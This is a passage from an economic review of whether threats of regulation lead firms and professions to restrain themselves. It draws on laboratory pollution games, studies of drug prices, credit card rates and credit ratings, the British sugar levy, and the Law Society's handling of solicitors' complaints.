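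Suter and colleagues tried to eliminate the first of these outcomes with a version in which the tax rose the further emissions exceeded the target. Each unit above 72 lowered the threshold by one unit, which cost every player another 7,500 tokens over the three taxed rounds. Even a player who expected no help from the others would then do best to cut emissions by about 14 units.

### Results without communication

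Four groups played each version. The table gives the number of rounds, out of a possible 18, in which each group met the target voluntarily. It also gives average emissions per player in the voluntary rounds, for the first and second halves of the policy period.

| Version | Rounds on target, by group | Emissions, first half | Emissions, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder threat | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 14.8 | 17.3 |
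| Harsher threat | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| Threat that grows with the miss | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Harsher threat, with communication | 18, 14, 18, 18 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Of the 12 groups that could not communicate, eight never met the target and only one met it in every round. Two others met it for five or six rounds and then never again, and one recovered after a period under the tax.

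The threat usually failed to achieve the target, but the harsher threat and the growing threat reduced emissions about as much as a simple tax on emissions above 72 that applied from the start. Players emitted about 20 units with no policy and about 13.5 under that tax. The clearest evidence that players changed their behavior in anticipation is from the first policy round, when no player had yet paid any tax or seen how the others would respond. In that round, 58 of the 72 players emitted 12 units or fewer.

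A group could miss its collective target even if most players responded to the threat. If each of six players has an 80% chance of doing their share, the chance that all six do so is only about 26%, although one player's extra effort can make up for another's shortfall. Suter and colleagues suspect that most of the players who held back had miscalculated. In a small side test, the tax depended only on a player's own emissions, so reducing them was the best choice regardless of what others did, but 2 of 8 players still failed to do so.

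Restraint also faded under the milder threat, where average emissions rose from 14.8 to 17.3 as players became convinced that others would not limit theirs.

The evidence that the severity of the threat matters is suggestive but limited. Each version had only four groups, so one unusually cooperative group can change the result, and a single group produced 18 of the 23 successful rounds under the harsher threat. Individual choices are somewhat more informative. Players made no reduction about 15 times per group under the milder threat and about 5 times under the harsher one.

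### What communication changed

In the last version, players facing the harsher threat could talk for up to five minutes before the first policy round and again every five rounds. They could not threaten each other or arrange side payments, and their agreements were not binding. The four groups met the target in 68 of their 69 voluntary rounds. The one failure happened because a player typed the wrong number, for which they apologised at the next discussion.

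The experiment did not test communication without the threat, but talk alone would probably have achieved little, because without the tax players gained nothing from each other's restraint. The tax gave them a reason to act, and after the discussions they could expect the others to act too. There was also almost no free-riding.

This is encouraging for professions, whose members usually belong to the same body and can discuss what to do. But the players had identical costs, so an equal split was the obvious agreement, and only six people had to accept it. Thousands of professionals, some in large firms and some practising alone, would find it harder to agree on what each should contribute.

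Members also can't easily replace an outside penalty with pressure on each other. In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer cite an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan in which formal penalties based on total pollution worked significantly better than informal sanctions among players.

Palm-Forster and colleagues ran a related game in which players stood to lose some or all of a subsidy if total pollution exceeded a target. This reduced pollution about as well as a tax and brought it close to the best level for society. In another version, players who installed an approved conservation technology were guaranteed to keep the subsidy. More of them installed it, but pollution was no lower overall, and society was worse off because players had chosen a more expensive way of reducing it. A regulator who exempts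 anyone adopting a visible measure may therefore increase its use without improving the result.

### Certain threats and bluffs

The penalty in these games is automatic. Players know how large it will be, the experimenter measures the total exactly, and no minister can drop the threat or fail to win a vote on it. The games therefore show how people respond to a fully credible threat, but not how a profession would respond to a speech threatening regulation that might never be enacted.

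The players also differed from professions in ways that could make a threat work better or worse on them. They were individuals playing for small sums for about an hour, with no clients and no reputation to protect. They also returned to self-regulation after three taxed rounds, whereas Segerson and Wu had assumed that the tax would be permanent. Losing self-regulation permanently should be a stronger deterrent, but it would leave a profession no chance to learn from a failure.

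Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) studied non-binding threats in a game where players contributed to a shared good and could announce beforehand how they would punish others for their contributions. These threats significantly increased contributions. In another version, players could also sanction someone whose actual punishments differed from those they had threatened. Threats then became milder, and cooperation fell to the level without threats or below it. So threats that may not be carried out can increase cooperation, at least between equals in a laboratory. This may not hold for a minister who tries to bluff a profession for years, since the profession can observe how earlier warnings ended.

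### Broad and deep programmes

In the pollution game, a group that achieves half of the required reduction still pays the tax. Legislators seldom apply such a strict rule, because they respond to voters, campaigners and colleagues, who may be satisfied with less than the full reduction.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how the breadth and depth of a voluntary programme affect support for government regulation. A programme is broad if many companies join it and deep if each of them does a lot. In one example, from Malhotra's (2019) summary of the research, participants first reported how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read that either half or all of the companies would use containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content, and answered the question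 again. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to a later article, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest self-regulation programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

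The researchers also simulated how often supporters of regulation would dominate. Supporters dominated in 68% of cases with no voluntary programme, 16% with a broad but shallow one, and 4% with a broad and deep one. Malhotra gives no figures for narrow programmes, but describes a slight reduction from "deep and shallow regulations", which in context seems to mean narrow programmes of either depth.

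A shallow programme that every company joined achieved about four-fifths of the reduction that a deep one did. Suppose the percentages were the probabilities of a law that would cost an industry 100. The broad but shallow programme would save the industry an expected 52, and making it deep would save only another 12. The industry would therefore deepen the programme only if doing so cost less than 12. The simulations do not predict legislation, but they show how firms might reduce the threat of it at low cost.

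The preference for breadth can also favour the less effective programme. If the companies are the same size and non-members use no recycled plastic, a programme in which half the companies use 70% recycled plastic averages 35% across the industry. One in which all of them use 30% averages 30%, yet it reduced demand for regulation far more. Malhotra suggests that people may regard an industry-wide programme as a true substitute for public regulation. This is reasonable, since a law would also apply to everyone, but broad participation does not establish how much the programme achieves.

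Free-riding also pushes firms toward undemanding rules. An industry needs nearly all of its members to join, and the easiest way to persuade reluctant ones is to ask little of them. Professions with compulsory membership have a further advantage, because a new code applies to every member as soon as it takes effect. The public may not look closely at how much the code requires.

Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". If greenwashing means making false or empty claims, this goes beyond the experiments, which tested weak programmes. In the packaging example, the companies would actually have used more recycled plastic. Symbolic compliance might work just as well if the public believed it, but outsiders could expose it. Malhotra suggests that third parties should monitor what companies do and tell the public.

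### From survey answers to votes

Real debates would also give people information that the survey left out. A campaign group would presumably point out that 30% is a low standard, and a journalist might find that some companies had missed it. Asking the same question before and after describing a programme may have encouraged participants to change their answers. Expressing less support for a packaging ban in a survey also has no consequences for the participant. At an election, voters choose between candidates on many issues, and officials face lobbying and party pressure when they vote. The topics were environmental, and people might react differently to a profession that had mishandled their own complaints.

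In *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2019) showed a constituent's message to American state legislators, the people who would have to carry out a threat to regulate. Some versions mentioned private politics, meaning attempts to change what companies do without going through government. Those versions made Republicans less likely to say they would take policy action or change their position, and made legislators of both parties less likely to engage with the constituent. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators get less credit for a change that happens this way and may think themselves less necessary. If so, a voluntary programme could weaken a threat even when voters still want a law, because legislators have less to gain from passing one. These, too, were stated intentions, however, and a legislator who sees little need for a law may change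 course after a scandal.

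## Statistical studies of firms facing possible regulation

Researchers have looked at whether firms showed restraint in drug prices, fuel prices, interest rates, pollution and credit ratings when new rules seemed likely. Because they seldom know what the firms expected, most compare firms within an industry, assuming that those with more to lose from regulation, or more influence over whether it happens, will show more restraint.

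### Drug prices and the Clinton health plan

In *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Ellison and Wolfram (2006) studied American drug companies during the health care debate of the early 1990s. In 1990, Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation, but no other major company joined it. The pressure grew after Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 and Hillary Clinton took charge of a task force on health reform. That spring, leaks suggested that the task force would control drug prices. By one measure, pharmaceutical shares lost over 40% of their value relative to the market during the year the administration prepared its plan.

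The plan that went to Congress in September 1993 would have extended Medicare, the public insurance programme for the elderly, to cover prescription drugs and used Medicare's buying power to obtain discounts. Medicare could also have refused to pay for new drugs the government considered too expensive, but the plan contained no general price controls. Its prospects were best in October 1993, and it failed in September 1994.

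The companies had a free-rider problem because it took more than 20 of them to make up 75% of the industry's sales. In March 1993 their trade association asked the Department of Justice for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could hold members' price increases to the rate of inflation. Nine companies, including Merck, had already made individual pledges, and another twelve followed that year. When the department asked why a formal agreement was necessary, the association mentioned independent audits and procedures for companies that broke the limit. The department refused the request on 1 October 1993.

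The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram collected the list prices of 106 of the best-selling drugs, counting each strength and package size separately. In the six months to October 1993, while the department was considering the request, 162 of these prices changed, and 82 rose by about 4.2%. No earlier period had more than one or two increases of that size, and increases had tended to cluster at round numbers such as 5%.

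The choice of 4.2% is puzzling because the association had proposed to follow consumer prices, and annual consumer price inflation had not exceeded 4% since July 1991. The only relevant figure of 4.2% that Ellison and Wolfram could find was the increase in producer prices for drugs in 1992, which the association's president had mentioned in a speech. If the companies took the number from there, they were limiting their price increases to their own industry's inflation rate from the year before.

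### Which drug companies joined in

Ellison and Wolfram drew on Glazer and McMillan's model of a monopolist threatened with regulation to measure each company's vulnerability in two ways. One was the average time left on its patents, weighted by sales, because a company whose patents will soon expire gains less by giving up profits now to protect later ones. The other was the share of its sales in types of drug used mainly by the elderly, because the government could most easily influence the prices of those drugs through Medicare. The two measures are almost unrelated. Amgen's patents had 20 years left on average, but it had no sales in those types of drug. Syntex's patents had only 1.5 years left, and all its sales were in those types.

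Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to use the 4.2% increase, although the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is somewhat stronger because the pattern was new. A year earlier, these companies had been significantly less likely to raise prices by around 4%. Patent life made no clear difference to the use of the 4.2% increase. Companies with long patents did increase their political donations more, which may have been another way of responding. But Amgen had both the longest patents and by far the largest increase in donations, so it probably accounts for much of that relationship.

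The cluster of price increases at 4.2% is good evidence that companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they restrained their prices. Ellison and Wolfram model 4.2% as a ceiling, which companies chose when they would otherwise have raised prices by more. But a well-known number can also become a target for companies that would otherwise have raised prices by less. Ellison and Wolfram cite research by Knittel and Stango on credit cards, in which legal price caps helped issuers collude even when the caps were too high to constrain them.

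Drug price inflation slowed sharply between 1992 and 1993, which suggests that 4.2% was more often a ceiling than a target. But changes in demand or industry structure could also explain the slowdown. The most affected companies show little sign of having raised prices faster after the plan failed. If the threat alone had held prices down, they would probably have rebounded somewhat, so the lack of a clear rebound slightly favours the other explanations.

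### List prices and the prices buyers paid

Drug companies publish their list prices, but most buyers negotiate discounts privately. The trade association had promised to restrain prices net of discounts, so Ellison and Wolfram also examined average transaction prices for virtually all antibiotics. They found nothing like the cluster at 4.2%. The only evidence of coordination in these prices is that their changes became more alike. The standard deviation of the changes was 5.8 percentage points in the six months to October 1993, the lowest of ten periods, compared with 8.2 a year earlier. But it had already fallen to 5.8 in the previous six months, most of which came before the association made its request.

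The average transaction price of an antibiotic rose by only 0.1% in the six months to October 1993, so a promise to limit price increases to inflation would not have constrained the typical product's price. For the 15 antibiotics in both sets of data, list prices rose by an average of 1.54% every six months between 1990 and 1996, while transaction prices rose by 0.20%. Limiting increases in list prices may therefore have cost the companies much less than it appeared to.

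The restraint in list prices probably had some effect on what buyers paid. Changes in list prices correlated at 0.72 with changes in what drugstores paid, but at only 0.23 with changes in what federal facilities paid. The restraint may therefore have helped drugstores and their customers while making little difference to buyers who already had large discounts. Transaction prices also varied less in 1993 among the more vulnerable companies, on both measures of vulnerability.

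Ellison and Wolfram suggest that the contrast may have arisen because the companies mainly wanted to look restrained, or because they tried to limit real prices and found it too difficult with so many products and buyers. Fifteen shared drugs are too few to settle the matter, and the rest of the comparison is between antibiotics and drugs of every kind. The contrast still fits Van Koten's prediction that self-regulators will improve what outsiders can see more than what is hidden from them. List prices alone would have provided much clearer evidence that the threat worked.

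### Oil companies and toxic releases

Earlier research on the 1979 oil crisis also focused on visibility. Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, compared the prices of major American oil companies with those of less visible ones and used television coverage of the crisis to measure political pressure. Coverage influenced the ratio of these prices for home heating oil but not for residual fuel oil, a heavier product that the same companies sold to customers such as electric utilities. The government did not control the price of either fuel at the time, so any restraint was voluntary. Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1989), in *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis*, found the effect on heating oil prices among domestic companies but not foreign ones.

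Ellison and Wolfram point out that the causation might run the other way, because rising prices attract television coverage. If the major companies adjusted their prices more slowly than others, they would have appeared to be holding prices down whenever prices and coverage rose together. The pattern does not appear in residual fuel oil, which counts against this explanation unless companies sold the two fuels under different kinds of contract.

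Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, found that large oil companies restrained their diesel prices when news coverage of the industry was extensive, but less so when the government was busy with other issues. This is some evidence that the companies feared new laws and were not just protecting their reputation with customers, because a busy government should matter more to a company that fears legislation than to one that fears losing customers. However, the study used television coverage to measure how busy the government was, and customers who watched the same news may have been distracted too. The companies also showed less restraint when instability in the Middle East gave them an outside reason to raise prices, which both politicians and customers might have accepted.

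Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model on pollution instead of prices. American plants must report their releases of certain toxic chemicals, and the economists compared these across states. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, since a campaign for a new law should be easier to organise where many people belong to such groups. Firms reduced their releases more in states with higher membership. This is evidence of what firms did and not just what they announced, although the plants report their own figures. But states with many conservationists probably also have stricter inspectors, more lawsuits, and employees and neighbours who object to pollution. Any of these could reduce releases even if nobody expected a new law.

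### Credit card rates and share prices

The threat that American credit card issuers faced in 1991 is unusually easy to date. On 11 November, President George H. W. Bush said at a dinner that he would like card rates to come down. One business day later, the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers charged 19.8%. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, searched major newspapers for articles mentioning Bush and credit cards and found none from the first eleven days of November and 140 from the rest of the month, so the issuers are very unlikely to have prepared for the threat.

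The threat was also brief. By 19 November, lobbying by banks and a White House retraction had made the House of Representatives unlikely to pass the cap. Some members of Congress then proposed revisiting the subject in 12 or 18 months and basing any action on what had happened to rates. Press reports suggest the threat had largely passed by late April 1992.

Average credit card interest rates, which had barely moved for years, fell by more than half a percentage point within a year of the threat of regulation and well over two points within three years. Stango compared nearly 200 issuers and counted the 20 largest as politically visible, because members of Congress talked almost exclusively about them. The estimates suggest that these issuers cut their rates by over one percentage point more than the others around the time of the threat.

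Competition could explain much of the fall in credit card rates. AT&T and other companies from outside banking had recently begun to issue cards and competed most directly with the large issuers. Better credit scoring also allowed issuers to offer lower rates to reliable customers. Stango accepts that these changes could account for a significant share of the fall. They also explain more easily than the threat of regulation why rates kept falling long after that threat had faded.

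Stango therefore turned to share prices. A company's price cut does not usually help its competitors, but it should benefit the whole industry if it makes a damaging law less likely. The large issuers' shares fell by over 10% in the ten days after Bush's remark, compared with nearly 4% for the market, although most of these companies held only about a tenth of their assets in credit cards. When an issuer announced a rate cut during the threat, its shares rose by more than 10% on average, after allowing for market movements, and its rivals' shares rose by 4 to 6%. Cuts announced at other times had no significant effect on either.

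The rivals gained without cutting their own rates, but the issuers that cut theirs gained more. This suggests that a large firm may find it worthwhile to act alone, as in Dawson and Segerson's model.

These results depend on only three announcements. Stango reports that the gains become smaller and less significant if the threat period is extended to include cuts that Banc One announced one day after the period's assumed end. The threat was also receding during these months for other reasons, so the shares might have recovered without any rate cuts. Rivals that had lost most in November gained most around later announcements, but a general recovery would produce the same pattern. Stango measured returns over at most eleven days around each announcement, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

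### Credit ratings after two crises

Clients of a profession usually care about quality as well as price. Credit rating agencies resemble professionals because they sell judgements about whether borrowers will repay, which investors cannot easily check in advance. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, politicians and investors criticised the agencies for recognising trouble too late. Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), in *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties*, found that ratings then became timelier, more accurate and less volatile.

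This is some of the best evidence that pressure can improve the quality of professional work. If an agency had downgraded companies at the first sign of trouble just to answer its critics, its ratings would probably have become more volatile and less accurate. Cheng and Neamtiu conclude that the agencies had not previously been using the best methods available to them or making their best efforts.

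It is less clear whether the threat of regulation caused the improvement. Cheng and Neamtiu attribute it to possible regulation, concern for reputation, or both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also tightened the rules on company accounts, so the agencies may have had better information.

The improvement also did not extend to all of the agencies' work. In 2007 and 2008, many highly rated securities defaulted, a large share of them built from mortgages. These defaults are consistent with Cheng and Neamtiu's finding, which concerns company ratings. But criticism of late corporate downgrades probably gave the agencies little reason to be strict about a newer, fast-growing product, especially since the issuers paid for the ratings. A threat of regulation may improve the conduct that provoked it without fixing a more serious problem elsewhere.

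Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies and for the Securities and Exchange Commission to penalise them. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang examined 26,625 announcements about corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012. They counted a rating as a false warning if it was below investment grade and the bond did not default within a year.

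| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 is the best) | 10.85 | 10.13 |
| False warnings, as a share of ratings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Change in bond price after a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Change in share price after a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |

Companies' finances recovered after the crisis, which may partly explain the apparent improvement in the first two rows. After adjusting for this, Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests they found them less informative.

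Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors may sue an agency that rated a failed company too highly, but nobody is likely to sue over a low rating for a company that survives, so the agencies could protect themselves by being pessimistic. The effect was strongest in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch, a smaller agency, and so had the most valuable reputations to protect. Critics had faulted the agencies for lateness in the first crisis and generosity in the second. The agencies corrected the fault each time, but their accuracy improved only after Enron.

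The economic recovery remains a possible explanation, although the results held when Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for market conditions, and changes around the 2001 recession did not follow the same pattern across industries. The study's definition of a false warning is also broad. Few bonds default within a year, even risky ones, so a justified return to stricter grading would look like a rise in errors. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study could not have detected a reduction in that more dangerous error.

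The study also provides a rough test of whether the agencies changed before the Act passed. Congress had been considering versions of the bill since July 2009. When Dimitrov and colleagues moved the start of the "after" period back to that month, the estimated effect on ratings in industries with little competition from Fitch fell by more than half. The agencies apparently responded more strongly as the law became more certain. But the first version of the bill contained little about rating agencies, so the agencies may have had little to anticipate in 2009.

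### Promises made under threat

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether firms kept promises to regulate themselves. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations, under a policy that offered lower penalties in return. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

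This runs against the idea that stronger threats produce better self-regulation. A facility that signs up because an official has threatened it may only want to end the pressure, so the threat can get a signature without improving conduct. The effect of inspections suggests that goodwill is not enough either. Firms kept their promises when they had made them fairly freely and knew that someone would check.

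Selection could account for part of the result. Regulators presumably threaten the facilities they trust least, and Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor records were less likely to keep their commitments. If the records don't include everything regulators know, the threatened facilities may have been worse from the start. The threats were also about enforcing an existing law. A profession trying to avoid a new regulator might take its promises more seriously, because it could lose the right to regulate itself if it broke them.

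### The British sugar levy and the voluntary programme

None of these studies directly compares a conditional warning with a rule that firms know is coming, but British policy on sugar comes closer to allowing that comparison. In March 2016 the government announced a levy on soft drinks that would begin in April 2018, and Parliament enacted it in 2017. Manufacturers would pay 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with 8 grams or more. The government did not offer to drop the levy if the industry improved.

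Many soft drink manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks before the UK's levy on sugary drinks began. When it took effect, the Treasury reported that more than half of manufacturers had already done so, and it had cut its forecast of first-year revenue from £520 million to £240 million. Scarborough and colleagues (2020) tracked the drinks on sale at British supermarkets and found that by February 2019 only 15% of the drinks covered by the levy had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, compared with the 49% they would have expected from earlier trends.

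In August 2016 the government also asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as biscuits, cereals and yogurts by 20% by 2020. The programme was voluntary, but the government warned that it would turn to other measures if progress was too slow. According to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, a government body, the sugar content of the products sold by retailers and manufacturers had fallen by only 3.5% by 2020, compared with 46% for drinks subject to the levy.

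Soft drink manufacturers made their early changes in anticipation of the tax, not to prevent it. Each could reduce its own bill whatever its competitors did. A biscuit maker that acted alone risked losing customers and would have had little influence on whether the industry reached 20% or whether the government legislated. Its position was much more like that of a professional whose profession has received a warning from a minister.

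The gap between 46% and 3.5% overstates the advantage of certainty, however. Manufacturers can fairly easily replace the sugar in drinks with sweeteners, but in biscuits and chocolate sugar also provides bulk and texture. Sugar fell by 13 to 15% in breakfast cereals and yogurts, which are easier to change than biscuits. Demand for sugary drinks may have been falling anyway. The levy also taxed every litre of drink with sugar content above a clear threshold, whereas the food companies did not know what the other measures would be. A more specific warning might have achieved more, even without a start date.

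## How solicitors in England and Wales lost control of complaints

In the 1990s the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, represented its members, regulated them and handled complaints from their clients. Between 1999 and 2003 ministers repeatedly warned that they would appoint an outside regulator to oversee complaints handling unless the results improved. They then appointed the regulator, and in 2007 Parliament passed an Act that moved complaints to an independent body.

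The Law Society's complaints office was called the Solicitors Complaints Bureau until 1996, the Office for the Supervision of Solicitors until 2004, the Consumer Complaints Service until 2006 and then the Legal Complaints Service. Solicitors paid for it through the annual fee for their practising certificates. Clients who were unhappy with how the office had handled a complaint could go to the Legal Services Ombudsman, a separate public official, who reviewed the file. The percentage of files the ombudsman found satisfactory became the main measure of how well the office handled complaints.

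The office's caseload fell sharply after the first threat, rose again, then fell more slowly under the regulator. The percentages below are for the year ending on the date shown.

| Date | State of the threat | Unresolved cases | Closed within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1999 | Reserve power enacted and targets set | Over 17,000 | – |
| End of 2000 | Deadline passes, power unused | Under 6,000 | – |
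| March 2003 | Warnings repeated | Over 8,000 | 48% |
| March 2004 | Regulator newly in post | 7,455 | 42% |
| March 2006 | First year of targets backed by fines | 5,985 | 55% |
| March 2008 | Act removing complaints already passed | – | 67% |
| December 2009 | Regulator's oversight ends | 5,006 | – |

### A power held in reserve

By 1999 the office had 17,000 unresolved cases and a waiting list of more than six months, according to the *Access to Justice Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999). In April, while the government was taking a wide-ranging bill on legal services through Parliament, a minister announced a reserve power over complaints. Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, shows that the power would cover barristers and other lawyers as well as solicitors, and that ministers would use it only if the professions failed to make real progress. In June ministers named the proposed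 regulator the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner.

Lord Irvine, the Lord Chancellor, was the minister responsible for the courts and the legal profession. On 23 July he wrote to the Law Society's president setting out targets, which a junior minister later read out in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1999). The office had to reduce its unresolved cases to 6,000 by 30 December 2000. After that, it had to close 90% of cases within three months and all of them within five. It also had to maintain the quality of its decisions, which the ombudsman would judge. On 27 July, the day the bill became law, Irvine told Parliament that he hoped not to have to appoint a Commissioner but would do so if the situation did not improve significantly (Hansard).

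This was an unusually clear conditional threat, because the letter set out in numbers what might persuade the government to leave the power unused.

The Law Society had already begun to act. Its ruling Council had approved a reform plan from the consultants Ernst & Young on 23 June, the day after ministers announced their plans for a Commissioner, according to Hansard. Its leaders wrote in the profession's magazine, the Law Society Gazette, that they believed external pressure gave them about 18 months to fix the system. This is direct evidence of motive, which the statistical studies of firms mostly lacked. But the consultants must have started work before the June announcement, and their plan aimed to clear the backlog by December 2000, so Irvine's deadline matched one the Law Society was already considering. Its leaders also had other reasons to act. Complaints were damaging solicitors'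 reputation, and opponents had used the backlog against them in a dispute over legal aid. The leaders also expected to have to pay for fixing the system even if an outside regulator took it over.

The consultants' plan would have cost just over £5 million, but by November the Law Society was investing £10 million. It recruited 150 staff, 100 of them caseworkers, and by January 2000 the caseload had fallen from its peak of more than 17,000 to 15,500, according to the Law Society Gazette. It fell to about 11,600 by the middle of the year and below 6,000 by the end. The office closed 28,973 cases in 2000, a third more than the 21,647 it closed in 1999 (Hansard 2001).

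### Why the backlog fell and quality did not improve

According to the Law Society Gazette's *Society bullish on complaints goal*, the Law Society met the target for the backlog but generally missed the other three, which covered the quality of decisions, the time taken and the number of cases that went on to the ombudsman.

Quality had fallen while the backlog was shrinking. Rose reported in *OSS backlog drops* that the ombudsman, Ann Abraham, was satisfied with 59% of the cases she reviewed in 1999–2000, compared with 64% a year earlier and 70% in 1996. Abraham thought that meeting the backlog target might be only a numerical victory. She told the Law Society Gazette, in *Society faces titanic battle with complaints*, that she suspected caseworkers were rushing cases so much that they missed obvious things.

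The backlog was the easiest target to check because it was a single number with a deadline, which ministers and journalists could follow from month to month. It was also the easiest to meet by spending money, since the Law Society could hire people to close files. Better decisions also required training and consistent procedures, and Abraham found that complainants took "pot luck" when the office assigned their cases.

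Martin (2000), chairman of the Law Society committee that oversaw the work, argued in *Performance, not promises* that the targets also conflicted in the short run. A case that had already waited 15 months could not meet a three-month limit, so closing old cases reduced the backlog but made the office look slower. These cases also lowered the quality score when they reached the ombudsman, because she criticised delay more than anything else. Martin pointed out that she had approved 80% of cases opened since September 1999.

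The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only cases that were opened, closed and reviewed within little more than a year, which left out the slowest ones. Since delay was the most common criticism, these cases would have scored well even if the decisions had not improved. Abraham said that the quality of decisions was also unacceptable in far too many cases.

Complaints were resolved faster, but still far more slowly than the target required. The average service complaint took 9.3 months in 2000, down from 11.1 months in 1999. The Law Society had some reason to expect further progress once the old cases were gone, since it was closing about 2,400 cases a month and a backlog of 6,000 was only two and a half months' work. But ministers relaxed the speed target before anyone could find out whether the office would reach it. For 2001 they asked it to close 50% of cases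 within three months and all of them within 18 months. They also raised the quality target from 64% to 70% and then 75%.

The fall in the backlog was more than symbolic compliance, because thousands of people who had been waiting received a decision. But the threat of regulation had its clearest effect on the size of the backlog, which was the easiest thing for ministers to measure.

### The relapse and the later warnings

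When the deadline passed, ministers did not appoint a Commissioner. David Lock, the junior minister in charge, called self-regulation a "privilege not a right" and put off the decision until July 2001. Allen reported in *OSS quality target* that early in 2001 Irvine told a committee of MPs that the Law Society had made real progress and he did not want to demoralise it with "excessive threats". He also complained that it had concentrated too much on the backlog, and warned that the government's patience would run out if speed and quality did not improve. In March 2002 another minister repeated the warning and promised a decision "in due course", according to Hansard (2002).

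By then the improvement was reversing. The caseload rose from about 5,400 at the start of 2001 to more than 8,000 by March 2003, and was approaching 9,000 a few months later, according to the Law Society Gazette's *OSS faces Whitehall threat*. In the first quarter of 2003 the office closed 46% of cases within three months, against a target of 60%. More than 1,000 cases were over a year old.

Glazer and McMillan's model predicts this kind of relapse when a threat recedes. The Law Society had missed three targets without losing anything, and ministers had responded by relaxing one of them, so it had reason to doubt that they would act the next time. But the office also faced an increase in complaints that the Law Society had not expected. It received 11,188 in the first nine months of 2002, 37% more than in the same period of 2001, as Rohan reported in *All law firms to face regular inspections*.

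The ombudsman was satisfied with 67% of cases in 2002, up ten percentage points from the year before, according to Hansard (2003). The score had fallen while the backlog was shrinking and rose while it was growing. This fits both Martin's explanation that old cases had pulled the score down and Abraham's suspicion that caseworkers had been rushing.

In October 2002 the Law Society's Council approved another £21 million over three years to pay for 30 more caseworkers and expand the unit that inspected law firms from 8 staff to 50. Inspections might prevent complaints, which the earlier rush to close files could not do. The office had 182 caseworkers by the summer of 2003, 47 more than at the start of the year.

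In September 2003 Lord Falconer, Irvine's successor, told the Law Society's annual conference that he welcomed the extra resources but that "it is still not enough", according to the Law Society Gazette. He announced that he would appoint a Commissioner with power to fine the Law Society.

### The Commissioner at work

Falconer chose Zahida Manzoor as Commissioner. She had become ombudsman earlier that year, and she held both posts from February 2004. She could set targets for the Law Society, audit its files and require an annual plan for meeting the targets. If the plan was inadequate, or the Law Society failed to follow it, she could fine the Society up to £1 million or 1% of its income, whichever was smaller, according to the Law Society Gazette.

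These powers resembled the graduated sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Ministers could previously only repeat the warning or appoint a Commissioner, but each year Manzoor could negotiate, criticise in public, or impose a smaller or larger fine. Her office never had more than 20 staff.

Manzoor and the Law Society spent more than ten months negotiating the first plan, according to the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2005–2006* (2006). She lowered her target for customer satisfaction from 72% to 68% and agreed not to fine the Law Society if the result was at least 65%. She thought the Law Society seemed more concerned about possible penalties than about improving its service.

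In 2005–06, the first year of the targets, the Law Society met three of the seven. It also spent £3.1 million less than the £37 million it had said it needed, and during the first five months it was about 25 full-time staff short. Manzoor did not fine it for these failures.

Manzoor fined the Law Society £250,000 in May 2006 because its plan for the following year left out some of her targets. According to the Law Society Gazette (2006), the Society replied that meeting them all would require about 425 caseworkers instead of 340. It argued that new recruits took nine months to reach full capacity and that it would have to make many of them redundant soon afterwards. Manzoor considered the targets fair and achievable. She accepted a revised plan in July and reduced the fine to £220,000.

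The fine was small compared with the cost of doing what she asked. The 2005–06 budget of £37 million was meant to support 407 staff, or about £91,000 for each post. Even at half that amount, another 85 caseworkers would have cost nearly £4 million a year, about 15 times the original fine and almost four times the largest fine she could impose. If the Law Society had cared only about money, it would have paid the fine. Its willingness to revise the plan suggests it also wanted to avoid bad publicity or preserve its position in the coming legislation.

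In June 2008 Manzoor imposed a second penalty, of £275,000, because the plan for 2008–09 again included only some of her targets. The Law Society Gazette reported that Shamit Saggar, who chaired the Legal Complaints Service, called the decision "completely unjustified", and Family Law reported that he demanded her removal. In *An A-Grade Service*, Hudson, the Law Society's chief executive, compared the decision to putting a pupil in detention for getting better marks.

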